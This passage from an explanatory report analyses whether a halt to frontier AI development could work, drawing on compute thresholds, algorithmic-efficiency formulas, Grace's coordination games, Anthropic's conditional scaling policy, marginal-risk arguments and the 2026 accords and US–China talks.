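Covering a high share of the world's chips may not be enough, because the number needed to build a dangerous system does not depend on how many exist. Suppose the world has 20 million H100s or their equivalents, and an agreement covers 99 per cent of them. The remaining 200,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, in about six days. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency to show how long smaller clusters would take, and gives their view of how easily governments could find such clusters.

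| H100s in the cluster | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |

If training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations, only actors with thousands of chips would have to agree, and governments can probably find them. If it takes 10²⁴, anyone with about $3 million for 100 chips could train one in four months.

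### How long would a partial halt last?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier. If only the leading companies stopped, and the developers of those open models kept up their pace, the frontier would start advancing again after about four months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

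Slowing the outsiders does far more than relying on the leaders' head start. Let L be the outsiders' lag in months, D the further months of progress at the present pace before AI becomes dangerous, and s the outsiders' speed as a fraction of that pace. If the leaders halt, the danger arrives after:

months until danger = (L + D)/s

If the leading developers are 24 months from building a dangerous AI and outsiders are 4 months behind them, a halt by the leaders alone delays the danger from 24 months to 28. If a chip shortage also halves the outsiders' speed, the danger arrives after 56 months. If the shortage cuts their speed to a quarter, it arrives after 112.

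Outsiders may depend on the leaders' published ideas and model outputs, in which case they would slow down once the leaders stopped. But they might speed up by hiring the leaders' researchers. Outsiders could also be further behind than they seem, because the leaders may have stronger unreleased models. Some open models come from American and Chinese companies, which an agreement between those two countries would cover.

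A limit on training has an expiry date for a different reason. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year as methods improve. If a dangerous system needs K times as many operations as the limit allows, and that need falls by a factor of r each year, the limit keeps working for:

years = ln K / ln r

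| How far the limit is below the danger | Need falls 1.5-fold a year | Need falls 3-fold a year | Need falls 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 times | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |

Nobody knows how far any limit is below the dangerous level, so *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a sharp and conservative line. The formula also assumes steady progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. Another invention like it would shorten 4.2 years to 2.4. Developers can also make a model more capable without a long training run, such as by giving it more time to work on each problem.

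Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2023 in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, and the MIRI draft allows it. But they would also have to lower the limit on the size of cluster that people can own without monitoring. If methods improved threefold a year, that limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them all.

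Anthropic, an American developer, has also proposed legislation with computing thresholds. It wants regulators to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace them with measures of what a model can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would keep the rules relevant, but a developer would have to train the model before anyone could measure its abilities.

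Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. If a ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a limit set 100 times below the dangerous level would last more than 11 years instead of about four. But many more people would have to comply. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have a basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring seems feasible because only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development now, but anyone who discovers a much more efficient method can publish it, and a treaty could not undo the publication.

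### Could five people stop it?

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say that AI could be a grave danger to humanity. She doubts that, if they decided together that they wanted to pause, they would fail to get the other necessary people to cooperate or to work out how to police the pause. One of those people is the leader of China, and she questions whether he would be impossible to persuade.

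Grace poses this as a set of questions, some of which have discouraging answers. Investors and directors can replace a chief executive who gives up a profitable business. Her list leaves out Meta and anyone who would remain outside a deal between the others and China. The five could halt the leading projects, but the four-month lag would matter unless governments restrained everyone else.

Grace's earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), argues that coordination doesn't always take an explicit agreement. For example, hardly anybody eats sand, because hardly anybody wants to. Many countries have also held back from human cloning and genetic modification of humans without negotiating a treaty with each other, although she thinks these technologies could have made them more competitive. If AI is as dangerous as some people think, spreading good information about it might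 achieve much of what a treaty would.

She illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1. If only one player builds and nobody dies, that player takes 10 from the other. If AI kills everyone, each player loses 10 on top of any building cost. If neither builds, both get 0. The table shows one player's average payoff in the other cases.

| Chance that building AI kills everyone | I build alone | We both build | Only my rival builds |
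|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

If building advanced AI poses no danger, the game is an arms race, and each player should build regardless of what the other does. If building is certain to kill everyone, which Grace calls a suicide race, neither should build, even if the other does. If the chance is 50 per cent, each player wants to do what the other does, so a promise to hold back is worth keeping as long as the other player keeps it too.

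With these payoffs, a player wants to build alone if the chance of extinction is below 45 per cent, and to build alongside a rival if the chance is below 90 per cent. Grace says that her numbers are made up and that extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 for each player instead of 10, building alone would stop being attractive at a risk of about 8 per cent. She reports that in surveys the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. So whether a few leaders could keep a promise to stop may depend on fairly small differences in how dangerous they think AI is, and on how much worse they think extinction is than losing.

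The essay also addresses objections to slowing down. Scott Alexander, a blogger, had listed the objection that a slowdown would mostly restrain American and safety-minded developers, leaving the world's fate to others. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because people like the jobs and cures that technology brings, and feared it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replies that many AI researchers also fear extinction, so asking them to be careful is a way to cooperate with them.

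Eating sand may be too easy a comparison, because nobody profits from it, whereas each step towards more powerful AI can bring in revenue long before anybody reaches a dangerous one. The restraint on human cloning is better evidence, because scientists and clinics could have profited from ignoring it. But a clinic that clones one baby doesn't endanger other countries, so the world could have tolerated a few clinics doing it.

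### Why won't a careful company stop alone?

Anthropic used to promise that it wouldn't train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 replaced this with promises that depend on what other companies do. The policy warned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

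The policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic says it often won't have enough information to be sure either situation applies.

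Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is one of the most dangerous situations and the one in which a delay would hurt Anthropic most. The second promise applies only if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, so a single reckless company can release Anthropic from it. One critic called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay explaining the change. Anthropic made smaller revisions to the policy in April.

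Whether it's better to stay in a race depends on how reckless the rival is and how likely each side is to win. Grace's 2022 essay includes a model in which two developers divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The rival puts all its effort into speed, an unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the rival is somewhat more likely than the careful developer to misuse a safe AI. Although these conditions seem to favour racing, the careful developer does best to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because its work makes the likely winner half as safe as it could be.

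This result depends on the rival using the research. Anthropic's argument would be stronger if the rival ignored it, or if only the developer with the best AI models could do useful safety research. Grace claims only that the right choice is much less obvious than people suggest when they talk of a race. She doesn't claim that her own models are very good.

### Does one more developer matter?

Another excuse for continuing is that others already create most of the risk, so one more developer adds little, which companies call marginal risk. *Marginal risk is BS* compares such a developer to a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, whose conduct wouldn't become acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless. The essay adds that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk should be between a third and a tenth, which is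 still far too much if the total is a serious chance of extinction.

A commenter replied with a calculation in which the share is much smaller. The commenter assumed that each developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, and only a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe. The first superintelligence decides everyone's fate because it stops any others, and each developer that succeeds is equally likely to be first.

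| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Risk added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points to the 86 per cent risk from the other two, or about a thirtieth of the total, and the essay's author accepted this correction. But with eight billion people alive, 2.9 points still represents about 230 million expected deaths. Each of the three developers adds only 2.9 points if the other two continue, yet the risk falls from 89 per cent to zero if they all stop.

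The third developer adds so little risk because the first two are almost certain to build a superintelligence anyway. If each of the three had only a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the total risk would be 12.8 per cent, and the third developer would add 4.1 points, close to a third of it. The excuse that one more developer makes little difference is therefore strongest when the danger is already extreme.

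The same model can also justify a careful developer joining the race. If the third developer's AI had more than about a 19 per cent chance of being safe, compared with 10 per cent for its rivals, joining would lower the total risk because the third developer might finish first. Another commenter said that people who work on AI usually justify it by arguing that they improve the odds. But this calculation compares joining two reckless rivals with leaving them to race alone. Persuading those two to stop would do far more good, and the calculation leaves out the chance that a third competitor makes them harder to persuade.

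Some companies' policies now include a version of the marginal-risk argument. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they measure a new model's risk against a world without modern AI or against the riskiest models already available. If the baseline is the riskiest existing model, each new model can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising, just as Glover's bandits emptied the bowls by taking one bean at a time.

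### What has anyone agreed to?

In June 2026, Amodei published an essay on AI policy alongside Anthropic's legislative proposal for testing frontier models in the United States. Amadori replied for the campaign group ControlAI, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, that surviving superintelligence requires global restrictions on developing powerful AI, not just on releasing it.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would take the first step too.

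Three of the four executives Grace had named in April were therefore publicly in favour of a slower pace by September. This partly tests her suggestion, with mixed results so far. They agreed quickly, but only two companies made firm commitments, and those were only to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said his own company had delayed a model but implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

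On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories include several leading American developers and the main designer of AI chips, but no Chinese developer. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

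The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. These two countries would found the MIRI treaty, and the treaty proposal suggests starting with measures like these to build trust. But neither the dialogue nor the accord limits how powerful a system anyone may train. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies could deny chips to anyone who refused such a limit, aren't part of either.
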